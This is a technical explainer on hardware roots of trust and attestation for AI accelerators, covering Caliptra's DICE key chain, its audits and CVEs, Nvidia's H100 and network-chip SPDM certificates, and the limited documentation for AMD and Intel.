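The founders said they shared an implementation for consistency and transparency. According to CHIPS Alliance, shared code helps companies avoid common mistakes and saves them from starting again with every product. Bryankel adds that companies can focus their hardening work and outside reviews on a single design. The project deliberately kept its scope small because competing companies can agree more easily on a few basic functions.

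A bug in shared code can affect every chip that uses it. Separate implementations are not always safer, though, since two SPDM libraries had the same session flaw.

Anyone may contribute to Caliptra or use it. According to the CHIPS Alliance slide presentation *Caliptra*, the four founding companies settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so three of them can overrule the fourth. They also decide who may use the Caliptra trademark.

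### From the UDS to the running firmware

Caliptra stores the seed of its UDS in fuses, in scrambled form. At a cold boot (a start from power-off), the hardware unscrambles the seed with a key built into the circuit, derives the first identity from it and erases the UDS. Even Caliptra's own ROM can't read the UDS, and it uses the resulting keys only through references to the key store.

The chain has five kinds of key:

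| Key | What enters the derivation | Who signs its certificate |
|---|---|---|
| IDevID | UDS | The vendor's certificate authority |
| LDevID | UDS and random bits that the owner adds | IDevID key |
| First-code alias | LDevID's CDI, hash of the first code, debug state and other settings, hash of the owner's firmware key | LDevID key |
| Runtime alias | First-code CDI, hash of the runtime firmware | First-code alias key |
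| Keys for the rest of the chip | Runtime CDI, update history, measurements of other firmware | Runtime alias key |

The IDevID depends on the UDS alone, so it survives firmware updates, like the certified key in Google's DICE profile.

Most of the detail enters at the third step, where the certificate for the first-code alias contains two hashes. One identifies the first code, and the other covers a group of settings: the chip's stage of life (blank, in manufacturing or in production), whether debugging is locked, whether someone has disabled the protection against old firmware, and which vendor and owner keys the chip accepts. Changing any of these changes the alias key and every key after it. The certificate also carries DICE's debug flag. If someone unlocks debugging on a running production chip, Caliptra clears its secrets before the debug port opens.

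Version 2.0 derives identities for both ECDSA P-384 and the post-quantum algorithm ML-DSA-87, and signs certificates with both.

### A second identity for the owner

Anyone who learns a chip's UDS can recompute its IDevID key and impersonate the chip. The UDS is most exposed before delivery. CHIPS Alliance asks vendors to consider whether their factory equipment could leak a UDS or program the same UDS into several chips. It also warns that an attacker in the supply chain has almost unlimited time to disturb the chip electrically until it reveals a key. Because the IDevID can't be renewed, the attacker could impersonate the chip for the rest of its life.

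The LDevID, or local device identity, limits this damage. It depends on the UDS and on *field entropy*, random bits that the owner adds after delivery:

1. The owner sets up the new chip in a controlled environment and tells it to program field entropy.
2. The chip mixes a value from the owner with the output of its own random number generator, and burns the result into fuses.
3. After a reset, Caliptra derives a new LDevID and certifies it with the IDevID key.
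4. The owner records the new LDevID. From then on, the owner accepts the chip only if its certificates lead back to that identity.

A thief who copied the UDS at the factory can't derive the new LDevID, because part of the input didn't exist yet.

The first weak point the specification describes is enrolment. A thief with the UDS can also use the IDevID key to certify a forged LDevID, so the owner can't rely on the IDevID's signature alone to trust the new identity. The owner also needs a set-up procedure that a remote attacker can't intercept.

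Field entropy doesn't protect against someone who reads the fuses after the owner has programmed them, for example when a chip goes back to the vendor for repair. Caliptra also has no general service for revoking LDevID certificates, so owners have to keep their own list of accepted identities or revoke a certificate higher in the chain.

The fuses can also run out, since Caliptra reserves only 256 bits for field entropy. The specification divides these bits into four slots in one passage and two in another, and a second-hand buyer may find every slot already used. Programming the slots is optional, and an owner who leaves them blank gets an LDevID that is no harder to steal than the IDevID.

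In a cloud, the provider normally owns the chips and would keep the list. A customer renting a GPU benefits from the list only if they trust the provider's version or obtain a copy. In Caliptra 2.0, an owner who wants to certify the LDevID with its own certificate authority must use a proprietary procedure, but a standard method over SPDM is planned.

### The owner's signature on firmware

Caliptra requires signatures on its own firmware from both the vendor and the owner. It reads the owner's public key from the firmware image at a cold boot. The chip can hold a hash of that key in fuses, in which case Caliptra rejects an image with any other owner key. If the fuses are blank, Caliptra accepts whichever owner key the image contains. A verifier can still detect a substitute, because the hash of the key goes into the first-code alias.

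This gives the owner a veto over the vendor's releases. A data centre that has fixed its key in the fuses can block a release until it has reviewed the code, but it can't run a version it has built itself, because the vendor must sign that too.

Fuses also hold a minimum security version. Caliptra rejects firmware below that version even when both signatures are valid, which blocks downgrades that secure boot alone can miss. Some vendors manage downgrades elsewhere and turn this protection off, which the first-code certificate records.

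### Signing for the rest of the chip

Caliptra's firmware is a small part of what runs on an accelerator. To cover the rest, each piece of the chip's firmware measures the next piece and sends the hash to Caliptra before starting that piece.

Some of this code runs before Caliptra's runtime firmware has loaded, and Caliptra's ROM can store at most eight measurements of it. If the chip produces more, it must disable attestation until the next cold reset. Otherwise, it could send a signed report that omits code it had run.

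Once Caliptra's runtime firmware is ready, it offers the DICE Protection Environment (DPE), a Trusted Computing Group interface that lets one component derive and use DICE keys for others. Caliptra keeps the measurements in a tree of contexts, and another component refers to its own context through a handle. The private keys stay inside Caliptra.

An accelerator can use Caliptra to answer SPDM requests. The responder runs on another processor on the chip. It receives the driver's nonce, assembles the reply, and requests a signature from Caliptra. Caliptra signs with a key derived from its own secret and the measurements it holds, and issues a certificate that lists those measurements. The runtime alias key signs the certificate, which links it to the vendor's root.

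This blocks the key theft that Hristozov and colleagues demonstrated. Malware that breaks into genuine firmware at runtime could still get signatures from Caliptra until the next restart, because the boot measurements haven't changed.

Caliptra can also replace its runtime firmware without restarting the chip, which could hide an earlier version from a verifier. Suppose one chip updates from version A directly to C, while another runs B in between, and researchers later discover that B was malicious. Both chips report C, but on the second chip, B may have tampered with data that C still uses.

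Caliptra therefore keeps a cumulative measurement as well as the current one. A verifier can check the cumulative measurement against a log of updates, as with SPDM's event logs. Version B could have changed the measurements that Caliptra holds in ordinary memory for other parts of the chip, but it couldn't remove its own measurement from the cumulative one.

### Passive and subsystem modes

Caliptra 1.x works only in what version 2.0 calls passive mode. The chip's boot ROM passes Caliptra's firmware to Caliptra, which checks, measures and starts it. The vendor's own security controller manages the rest of the chip's boot and sends measurements to Caliptra during boot.

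Version 2.0 added subsystem mode, in which Caliptra also decides which firmware may run. It comes with a second processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), for code specific to the chip:

1. The server's management controller, or a similar component, streams Caliptra's firmware into the chip. Caliptra's ROM checks and starts it.
2. Caliptra receives and checks a signed manifest of the chip's other firmware.
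3. It loads the MCU's firmware into memory that the MCU can't yet access, compares the hash with the manifest and lets the MCU start.
4. The MCU fetches the remaining firmware, and Caliptra approves each piece before it runs.

| | Passive mode | Subsystem mode |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra's main job | Identity, measurement and attestation | The same, plus secure boot and recovery |
| Who brings in Caliptra's firmware | The chip's boot ROM | Caliptra's ROM, from a streaming interface |
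| Who approves other firmware | The vendor's security controller | Caliptra |
| Where the SPDM responder runs | A processor on the main chip | The MCU |

The difference affects how much a verifier must trust. Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *Caliptra Security Assessment*, an audit by the security company NCC Group, pointed out that in the only arrangement then available, Caliptra couldn't verify the code that loaded it, so measurement of the chip really started with the vendor's loader. They urged the project to let Caliptra fetch its own firmware.

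Subsystem mode does most of this, but some of the vendor's code still runs before Caliptra starts. The MCU's ROM sets up parts of the chip, supplies Caliptra's less sensitive fuse values and releases Caliptra from reset. The project provides an example ROM, which each vendor adapts.

### Versions 2.0 to 2.2

Besides subsystem mode and post-quantum certificates, version 2.0 can check ML-DSA-87 signatures on firmware. It also protects the request for a factory certificate from tampering. With version 1.0, someone between the chip and the vendor's certificate authority could have substituted a request to certify their own key.

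Version 2.1, from October 2025, added the post-quantum key exchange ML-KEM. It also added L.O.C.K., a system Microsoft developed with Google and three drive makers to manage the keys of self-encrypting drives.

For version 2.2, CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes a USB 2.0 connection as another way to stream firmware into the chip at boot. Caliptra can later hand the connection to a controller that runs the vendor's own management protocols. Google, Microsoft and the non-profit chip developer lowRISC also extended the tests for the circuit design.

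### What audits and bug reports have found

Microsoft hired NCC Group to review Caliptra's ROM, first code and runtime firmware in August and September 2023, before the release of version 1.0. Two consultants spent a combined 30 working days on the review. NCC Group's *Public Report Caliptra Security Assessment* gives a total of 26 vulnerabilities, all of which the project dealt with before publication.

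The worst flaw, in the ROM, let the rest of the chip interfere with a shared hashing circuit so that Caliptra checked a clean firmware image but loaded a malicious one. Several others were in the DPE. A change in one context could alter the measurements used to derive another context's keys, and an attacker could learn secret handles by timing Caliptra's responses.

Kisliakov and colleagues praised the decision to write the firmware in Rust and found only one minor memory error, though they couldn't review all of the hundreds of sections where the programmers had turned off Rust's protections. They were less impressed by the defences against electrical glitches, which existed only in software and left some critical functions unprotected. They wrote that sensors in the silicon are the most effective defence, but Caliptra's specification leaves physical design to the vendor.

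More flaws became public in 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) describes one that let an attacker bypass Caliptra's check of MCU firmware during a live update. It was rated high severity, at 7.2 out of 10, and affected runtime versions 2.0.0, 2.0.1 and 2.1.0. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) lists 2.0.2 and 2.1.1 as fixed and credits a team at Nvidia.

Another flaw undermines attestation itself. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), an attacker who controls the MCU's firmware can replace Caliptra's new firmware after the ROM has checked it but before it loads. Attestation still reports the hash of the image that passed the check, so the hash would match what a verifier expects. This is the same kind of weakness as the worst one from 2023. The official severity score is only 5.6 because the attacker must already control the MCU and reach unprotected memory.

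That flaw is harder to deal with than the first because it is in the ROM itself, in versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) notes that mistakes in a boot ROM or circuit design stay in every chip already made. A vendor could still make the attack harder by restricting which memory the MCU can reach.

Less serious flaws affected debugging and encryption. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-11836* describes how permission to debug one chip also worked on others with the same unlocking authority. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-6458* describes an integrity check that could miss changes to the first portion of encrypted data.

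MacDonald and colleagues reviewed 295 changes that developers made to the core firmware after a release in March 2026 and found 34 fixes for security-relevant bugs. Only five of the 34 had an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Rust doesn't prevent missing permission checks, faulty authentication or signature checks, or gaps between checking something and using it, which together accounted for 15 of the 34.

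The researchers, some of whom work on Caliptra, also built a team of AI agents to look for new bugs. Maintainers confirmed 37 of the agents' reports on the runtime firmware, though some are duplicates from separate scans. The definition of a bug was broad and included missing defences that matter only if an attacker also has physical access. When maintainers judged the same report independently, they agreed only about half the time. The numbers are therefore a poor measure of how easily someone could break into a real chip.

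Outsiders can examine this code cheaply. An average scan of the runtime firmware cost between $8 and $180 in model fees. Attackers can afford that too, so the benefit of openness depends on how quickly the project finds bugs and vendors ship fixes. Closed roots of trust may have just as many bugs, but nobody outside the vendor can make a comparable count.

Researchers have also questioned Adams Bridge, the circuit that computes ML-DSA and ML-KEM. It disguises secret values so that an attacker can't infer them from the chip's power use. *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026) cites a power-analysis result against the first release and a separate design review that found the signing circuit didn't fully mask the key. Iskander and Kirah (2026), in *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware*, found that each shuffled layer has only 64 possible orderings,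 far fewer than a full shuffle would allow. Their finding is a reason for more testing, but it isn't evidence of a working attack. They didn't recover a key from a real chip, and the third version of their paper withdraws many earlier results.

### What stays with the vendor

Public source code shows how Caliptra should work, but not what a factory put into a particular chip. The specification leaves manufacturing, the analogue circuits, protection against physical attack and certification to the vendor. The vendor also supplies the fuses and the protection they give the UDS. Caliptra scrambles the stored seed, but CHIPS Alliance considers any key built into the circuit to have little lasting value, because an attacker can extract it by destroying a single chip.

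The Caliptra trademark offers some assurance. Keysight's *Caliptra™️Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness* explains that products must pass an audit before their makers can claim to use Caliptra. In subsystem mode, the vendor must use the main hardware blocks unchanged. A buyer still depends on the auditor to confirm this and on the factory to build the design the auditor reviewed.

The source code also doesn't let anyone inspect the vendor's certificate authority, which determines which IDevIDs count as genuine. If an insider or intruder got the authority to certify a key held outside any chip, that key could support a complete set of false certificates. The code in real Caliptra chips would be unchanged, so reading it wouldn't reveal the fraud.

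Customers can learn the most about Caliptra's own firmware. Each image records the exact source code version it was built from. If the build is reproducible, an outsider can compile that version and compare the hash with the one in the chip's certificate. Caliptra can also provide a hash of the accelerator's main firmware that is signed just as well, but if the vendor keeps the source private, the customer can't check what that firmware does.

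## How do Nvidia's GPUs and network chips use DICE and SPDM?

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from the company's Hopper generation, answers SPDM requests and signs its reports with a key that appears to depend on its firmware, as a DICE key would. Nvidia hasn't published a full specification of this part of the GPU, so the most detailed account comes from outside researchers. Nvidia's network chips use both standards, and the company's documentation describes each certificate.

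### How researchers studied the H100

A team from IBM Research and Ohio State University inferred the GPU's design from the outside. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) gave the first account, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) revised it. The team examined confidential-computing mode, in which the GPU works for a protected virtual machine and blocks the rest of the server from accessing most of the GPU's registers and memory. Their test server had AMD processors and eight H100s, and they assigned one GPU to a virtual machine for the experiments.

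The GPU's firmware is closed, but Nvidia publishes the source code of its kernel driver, so the researchers added code to the driver to follow its exchanges with the GPU. They also intercepted certificates and reports passing through the driver and nvTrust, Nvidia's attestation software. They substituted a modified encryption library for the one used by CUDA, the mostly closed software that runs programs on the GPU, and watched which keys it used. They compared their findings with Nvidia's patents, talks and forum posts.

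Their evidence is therefore strong for anything that passes between the driver and the GPU, such as certificates and key names, but much weaker for what happens inside the chip.

### How the H100 starts

Three small processors on the chip handle most of the security work: the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and the Secure Processor, which Nvidia calls SEC2. Gu and colleagues describe this order of events:

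1. On boards that have one, a separate security chip checks the FSP's firmware. Nvidia calls this chip an external root of trust. The FSP's own boot ROM checks the same firmware again.
2. The driver places two signed firmware images for the GSP in ordinary system memory. One is the GSP's first mutable code, and the other is the resource manager, which runs the GPU from then on.
3. The driver tells the FSP where to find the first image. The FSP copies the image, checks Nvidia's signature and lets the code start.
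4. The first code copies the resource manager into the GPU's memory, checks it and starts it.
5. The GSP starts SEC2, which decrypts incoming data and checks signed commands.

The source for the last step is an Nvidia engineer's answer in a 2024 thread on Nvidia's developer forum about the GPU's root of trust and SEC2. In 2025 the researchers speculated that the GSP checks a signature on SEC2's firmware too, but they couldn't see the exchange.

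The driver thus supplies most of the GSP's firmware each time the GPU starts, so an owner can change that firmware by installing a different driver release.

### The SPDM session and its keys

The GSP contains the GPU's SPDM responder, and the driver in the virtual machine is the requester. During start-up they open a session with a Diffie-Hellman exchange, according to Nvidia's white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. The driver and the GPU then derive all their other keys from the session's shared secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 of them on the H100:

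| Part of the GPU | Number of keys | What they protect |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 6 | Commands and replies, small memory transfers, reports of memory faults |
| SEC2 | 6 | Commands and data from the processor, including orders to wipe memory |
| Eight copy engines | 32 | Bulk data, with separate keys for each direction and for user and kernel software |

The protected virtual machine and the GPU can't read each other's memory. To send a model to the GPU, the software encrypts it and places it in a shared buffer that the cloud provider can also read. A copy engine fetches the encrypted data and decrypts it inside the GPU. Each channel keeps a counter that changes with every message, so an old message fails verification if someone resends it.

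These keys originate in the driver, so a malicious driver could leak them. The GPU's report doesn't cover the driver (see the section on reference values), so a customer who checks only the GPU could open a valid SPDM session from a driver that leaks its keys.

Nvidia decides what to encrypt with the shared secret that SPDM supplies, and the researchers found gaps in that part of the design. The driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GSP but leaves the queue's bookkeeping data readable, including the pointers to the next command. Someone who controls the host could watch the traffic and might reorder, repeat or drop commands by changing the pointers. The researchers also timed 4,394 memory transfers and found that the largest, at 4,096 bytes, took noticeably longer than the small ones, so timing could reveal a transfer's size. They reported their findings to Nvidia and recommended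 encrypting the bookkeeping data and disguising the timing.

The researchers never recovered a user's model or data this way. But they couldn't follow most of what CUDA does with user data, and they label their account of it as speculation. They assume that the copy engines encrypt models and programs with the keys they saw CUDA fetch.

### The certificates and the report

The GPU's certificate chain has five certificates:

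| Certificate | Source | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The verifier's own copy | Starting point for trust in Nvidia's certificates |
| Model | Driver | Links the root to the provisioner |
| Provisioner | Driver | Certifies individual GPUs |
| Device identity | GPU | Identifies one GPU |
| Attestation | GPU | Certifies the key that signs reports |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier discards it. If the verifier relied on it, a compromised driver could get a complete set of false certificates accepted by supplying a false root with them.

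After checking the chain, the verifier requests a report with 64 measurement records. Each record has fields for the measurement format, size and hash, much like the SPDM measurement blocks described earlier. A separate part of the report lists the driver and VBIOS versions, which the verifier needs in order to find the right manifests. If every check succeeds, the user can switch the GPU to a ready state so that CUDA programs can run.

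It is unclear which processor signs the report. According to Nvidia's patents it is SEC2, but according to a 2023 talk by Nvidia staff it is the FSP. The engineer in the forum thread says it is the GSP, which has one compartment for reading and writing SPDM messages and another for signing them. Gu and colleagues don't think the choice between SEC2 and the FSP affects security, since customers have to trust both. The separation inside the GSP could matter more because, if it works as intended, a bug in the code that reads SPDM messages wouldn't by itself expose the signing key.

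### Is the GPU's scheme DICE?

For the H100, the public evidence covers only some of the steps that DICE requires.

The best evidence that Nvidia's GPUs use DICE comes from Nvidia's verifier, which checks that the "FWID" in the GPU's certificate matches the report. FWID stands for firmware identifier, DICE's term for a hash of measured firmware. The GPU's certificate therefore identifies its firmware, as a DICE certificate does.

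Gu and colleagues have given two conflicting accounts of how the GPU derives its attestation key. In 2025 they wrote that the GPU measures certain security fuses, which Nvidia sets in the factory, and derives the key from those measurements. In 2026 they wrote that the GPU mixes a fused secret with "specific firmware measurements". The 2026 account matches the basic DICE calculation, but the 2025 account doesn't, because the key would stay the same whatever firmware the GPU ran. The researchers don't label either account as speculation, although they couldn't observe the calculation, which takes place inside the chip.

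The difference matters if an intruder copies the key. If the key depends only on fuses, repairing the firmware doesn't replace it, and the stolen copy remains valid until Nvidia revokes the key's certificate.

The chain also has only one certificate below the device's identity. Unlike the device in the three-layer DICE example, the GPU therefore probably doesn't give each layer of firmware its own key. If so, a verifier would learn about the later layers only from the 64 records.

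Nvidia says explicitly that its network chips support DICE, but it has been less direct about the GPU. In the forum thread, the questioner mentioned knowing the DICE specification, and the engineer referred them to a recorded talk on how the GPU derives its attestation key. The engineer never said in the thread that the GPU implements DICE. The safest description is that the H100's design resembles DICE, but outsiders can't yet tell whether it meets the hardware specification.

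An owner could test part of the 2026 account by recording the public key in the attestation certificate over several restarts, then installing a driver that changes the first code the GSP runs. The account would be supported if the key stayed the same through the restarts and changed with the new code. The test wouldn't show how the GPU protects its secret.

### What the network chips support

Training clusters depend on network chips to carry data between machines, and Nvidia lists five that support SPDM 1.1. The ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 adapters connect servers to the network. BlueField-3 is an adapter with its own general-purpose processors, and the NVLink 6 switch connects GPUs directly to one another.

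According to Nvidia's *SPDM DSP0274* (2025), the devices handle the seven requests described earlier, from `GET_VERSION` to `GET_MEASUREMENTS`, and an eighth that retrieves a response the device needed more time to prepare. They hash with SHA-384 and sign with ECDSA on the P-384 curve. SPDM 1.1 has no post-quantum algorithms, so a chip limited to that version would have no other signature algorithm to use if P-384 became unsafe.

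Nvidia's list of capabilities includes signed measurements but not the flag for freshly calculated ones, so the values may date from the last reset.

The list of requests includes none for opening a session. Nvidia's *Secure Messages using SPDM* offers support for encrypted messages only on request. On the GPU, by contrast, confidential computing depends on the session, so two Nvidia products that both "support SPDM" can use it quite differently.

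### Six certificates, two of them made at boot

Nvidia's *BlueField-3 Certificates* sets out the chain in slot 0, and ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 have the same arrangement:

| Certificate | Where it comes from | What it contains or does |
|---|---|---|
| L1 to L3 | The chip's firmware image | Upper part of Nvidia's chain |
| L4 | Nvidia's production line, which puts it in write-protected memory | Last certificate that Nvidia issues in advance |
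| L5 | The chip, at each boot | Hash of the hardware configuration and first mutable code |
| L6 | The chip, at each boot | Hash of the runtime firmware, and the key that signs measurements |

Altering the runtime firmware changes the hash in L6, and altering the first code changes the hash in L5, so a verifier can tell which of the two has changed. A GPU owner may not be able to tell this from the GPU's numbered records.

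Customers can add their own certificate chains in the other slots. SPDM added a standard request for installing certificates only in version 1.2, so a chip with version 1.1 needs another method. Before relying on an added chain, an owner should ask which key the new certificate would cover. If it covered the key in L6, an ordinary firmware update would make the certificate useless, because DICE would give the chip a new key.

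### The wrong identifier

Each extension in a certificate begins with a number called an object identifier, which software uses to determine how to read the data that follows. The Trusted Computing Group assigned 2.23.133.5.4.1 to TcbInfo, the extension where BlueField-3 puts the plain firmware hash mentioned earlier.

Nvidia acknowledges the mismatch and says it arose because BlueField-3 follows revision 0.93 of the early DICE draft. ConnectX-8 follows the same revision. A newer edition of the guide, Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, still gives this explanation for BlueField-3. Nvidia's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* lists the identifier as 2.23.133.5.4.1.1, one level below the reserved number, so the two structures no longer share a number.

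The hash on BlueField-3 is still useful, and the label doesn't make it easier to forge. But when a verifier written for the published standard finds the TcbInfo identifier in the certificate, it tries to read a list of fields and gets a bare hash. Depending on how its programmers handled errors, it may reject a genuine chip or ignore the firmware hash. Ignoring the hash would be worse, because the verifier would lose the evidence that altered firmware can't change. To avoid both outcomes, the programmers have to add a special case for these chips.

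A plain hash also leaves out the rest of TcbInfo, including the debug flag. On ConnectX-8, Nvidia reports debugging in an SPDM measurement block. The block covers three kinds of unlocking token, used for debugging or customer support. It shows whether each kind is in use and whether anyone has applied it since the last reset, which is more detail than a debug flag gives. But altered runtime firmware could hide the tokens, and the verifier would then have to detect the alteration from the hash in L6.

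Certificates from BlueField-3 and ConnectX-9 require different software to read, but a buyer who asks only whether each chip "supports DICE" would get the same answer for both. It is more useful to ask for a sample certificate chain and run it through the verifier before buying.

### Blackwell and Vera Rubin

Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* says that customers can attest a single GPU from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, with the same software and steps they use for Hopper, and that the results have the same structure. These similarities don't show that Blackwell GPUs derive their keys in the same way as Hopper GPUs.

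The start-up sequence may differ between Hopper and Blackwell. Gu and colleagues infer from the driver's code that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, which the FSP does on Hopper. They suggest that Nvidia is moving the early security work into SEC2.

The bigger change is that Blackwell also encrypts traffic between GPUs, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. On Hopper, a protected virtual machine can use eight GPUs together, but the traffic between them is unencrypted. Blackwell hardware can also use TDISP and PCI Express link encryption in place of the shared buffer. But according to the release notes for version 590 of Nvidia's driver, both generations still used the buffer. Gu and colleagues note that Linux gained its first support for the new method only in February 2026.

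The next generation, Vera Rubin, extends attestation to a whole rack. In a June 2026 conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026) of Nvidia described the problem of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system. Valid signatures from every chip don't prove that the chips are in the same rack, since a fake component could forward questions to a genuine one elsewhere. They listed this as an open problem, along with inconsistent implementations of the standards across the industry. Nvidia's results for a GPU can already include identifiers for its connections to the switches, which a verifier can compare with the evidence from the switches.

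### Attestation outside confidential-computing mode

Most owners of these GPUs may want proof of the firmware even if they don't need a protected virtual machine, but Nvidia's attestation tools on Hopper are for confidential-computing mode. Earlier GPUs offer less. According to a reply in the November 2024 forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, the previous generation, Ampere, had SPDM only as "more of a proof-of-concept", which left "effectively just Hopper".

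Starting with Blackwell, Nvidia's GPUs support attestation in ordinary mode, according to the installation guide for Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that Nvidia sells. The service collects health data from an owner's GPUs through a program on each server and sends the attestation evidence to NRAS, Nvidia's own verification service. Hopper GPUs can use Fleet Intelligence, but without attestation. Nvidia's 2026 announcement confirms this difference and adds Vera Rubin to the generations that support attestation.

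An owner of Blackwell servers can check that the GPUs are genuine and that their firmware matches Nvidia's reference values without turning on confidential-computing mode. Outside that mode, however, the host's administrators can read the GPU's memory and change its registers, even if the firmware matches. A company renting a GPU from a cloud it doesn't trust therefore needs confidential computing as well as attestation to protect its data.

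### What the management controller can read

The server's management controller normally has wide access to the hardware. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs in confidential-computing mode block every path from the controller to a customer's data and let it read only anonymous information about the card's health. The host's main processor loses access too. Gu and colleagues read all of the roughly 4.2 million register positions on an H100 from the host, and 1,042 returned a value other than zero or an error. Nvidia hasn't documented what most of the registers do, so the researchers couldn't say whether those 1,042 reveal anything sensitive.

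But the controller can collect evidence that the customer's virtual machine can't reach. The external root of trust controls the flash memory that stores the GPU's firmware. The Nvidia engineer explains in the forum thread that it is also an SPDM responder and attests itself and the flash's contents "out-of-band", meaning without going through the GPU's driver. The customer gets the GPU's 64 records but not this second report, unless the provider passes it on.

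Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* shows how such a system works in a switch tray for the GB200, a rack-scale Blackwell product. Five external roots of trust each cover one component:

- the management controller's firmware
- the boot firmware of the tray's processor
- the configuration of a programmable chip
- the firmware of the first NVLink switch
- the firmware of the second NVLink switch

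Each root of trust measures its own firmware and both of its component's flash memories. The controller gathers the signed measurements over SPDM 1.1 and makes them available through Redfish, the DMTF's web interface for managing servers. An outside verifier logs in, sends a nonce and fetches the result when it is ready.

The verifier should always supply the nonce itself. Nvidia also lets users request the same measurements from the command line, where the nonce is optional and the controller generates one if the user omits it. The user then has to trust the controller not to reuse an old nonce with an old response. Nvidia's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* requires the client to generate a new nonce for each request to the controller on BlueField adapters.

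The management controller can also query the network chips. According to Nvidia's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0*, all five chips and the external roots of trust support SPDM over MCTP, the server's internal management connection. The data-centre operator can therefore check the adapters and switches without disturbing the customer's work.

The external roots of trust give owners less control than the network chips do. Nvidia's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) says that the roots of trust have certificates that comply with DICE standards, but accept only certificates from Nvidia. An owner can put its own certificate on a ConnectX-9 to recognise that adapter later, but to recognise an external root of trust, the owner has to keep a list of the identities that Nvidia certified.

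## Which other AI accelerators implement the standards?

AMD advertises both DICE and SPDM for its newest data-centre GPU, the MI455X, but its launch documents don't include the versions, certificates or reference values an outsider would need to check the claim. Google and Microsoft have committed to building Caliptra into their own chips, without naming the chips. Intel's technical paper on its Gaudi 3 accelerator doesn't mention DICE, SPDM or Caliptra.

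Technical documentation is the strongest evidence that an accelerator implements the standards, because it gives enough detail for someone to write a verifier. Nvidia (2025), for example, lists the code of every SPDM request that its network chips accept. A marketing statement is weaker because it only names a feature. It is still some evidence, since a company that invents features risks trouble with its customers, but even a true statement can be of little use. SPDM makes only three requests mandatory, so a GPU could "support SPDM" without signing anything. A commitment to implement the standards in future chips is even weaker, because plans can change.

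### AMD Instinct

In May 2025, AMD published datasheets for two of its Instinct data-centre GPUs, the MI350X and MI355X. Both datasheets include the sentence "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation verifies GPU authenticity". They also list secure boot and secure updates, but they don't mention SPDM.

The datasheets don't define "platform-level", so it is unclear whether each GPU has its own identity or shares one with the rest of its baseboard. AMD supplies these GPUs on baseboards that hold eight. A verifier could check GPUs with their own identities one by one, but with only a baseboard identity, it might not notice that someone has swapped a GPU. AMD's longer paper on CDNA 4, the design behind both GPUs, doesn't clarify the term, as its chapters on compute, memory, communication and software never mention DICE, SPDM or attestation.

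The next generation, the MI400 series, has two main models. The MI455X goes into Helios, a rack of 72 GPUs for large AI companies, and the MI430X is for scientific computing and government-backed AI systems. AMD lists the MI455X's launch date as 23 July 2026.

For the MI455X, AMD's white paper on the chip's design describes a root of trust in the GPU's silicon "with support for" SPDM, and its July brochure for Helios lists "device-level DICE identity and attestation" (AMD, 2026). Neither passage gives a version number. The change from "platform-level" to "device-level" may reflect a new design or just new wording.

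The white paper also says SPDM provides "a hardware root of trust to prevent the use of untrusted firmware". SPDM only carries requests and responses, so other parts of the GPU must provide the root of trust and secure boot. The GPU may well have both, but a programmer couldn't build a verifier from the white paper's description.

The Helios brochure also advertises "runtime attestation", and AMD's product page *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure* advertises "continuous attestation at every layer". These phrases could mean that the GPU signs the same boot-time measurements again on request, or that it measures its firmware again while it runs. Only the second could reveal that an attacker had altered the code after boot. If AMD published the GPU's list of capabilities, SPDM's flag for freshly calculated measurements would help to show which one AMD means.

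The same claims may not apply to the MI430X. The DICE claim comes from a brochure about Helios and the MI455X. In its launch notice for the whole series, AMD (2026) mentions secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs but doesn't name DICE, SPDM or Caliptra.

The MI455X has two other features that matter to a verifier:

- **It can serve several customers at once.** The owner can divide it into up to eight partitions, each for a different virtual machine. The owner chooses the layout at boot, so the GPU could include it in its measurements. A customer who rents one partition would want it there, because a hash of the firmware alone may not show how the GPU is divided.
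- **It has more than one connection to the outside.** The GPU has a dedicated link to AMD's server processors as well as PCI Express. The usual way to carry SPDM from the main processor, and the TDISP protocol for protected virtual machines, both belong to PCI Express. Customers therefore need to know which link carries the SPDM messages and which links the protection covers.

### An AMD card with better documentation

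AMD has published this kind of detail for a different product, the Alveo MA35D video processing card. AMD's *SPDM Attestation* describes both the measurements that the card returns over SPDM and a signed CoRIM file that contains the expected values. Each entry in the file has a key that matches the index of an SPDM measurement, so a verifier knows which values to compare.

One of the card's measurements consists of the version numbers of three pieces of firmware, at three bytes each. The verifier can read which releases the card reports running directly from these nine bytes. As in the ConnectX-9 example, version numbers alone wouldn't reveal altered firmware, but AMD's file format also supports hashes.

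The MA35D belongs to a product line that AMD acquired with the chip maker Xilinx, so its documentation doesn't show how Instinct GPUs work. But it does show that AMD can publish a list of measurements and a reference file. If AMD published both for the MI455X, along with its root certificate, the evidence for that GPU would include technical documentation instead of only a marketing statement.

### Intel Gaudi

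Intel's 24-page technical paper on Gaudi 3 (2024) covers the chip's processors, memory, networking and software, but doesn't mention DICE, SPDM, attestation or secure boot. SPDM could run over the boards' PCI Express link to the host or over the two-wire bus that the management controller uses to monitor them. The paper also lists a port for low-level debugging but doesn't explain how Intel locks it.

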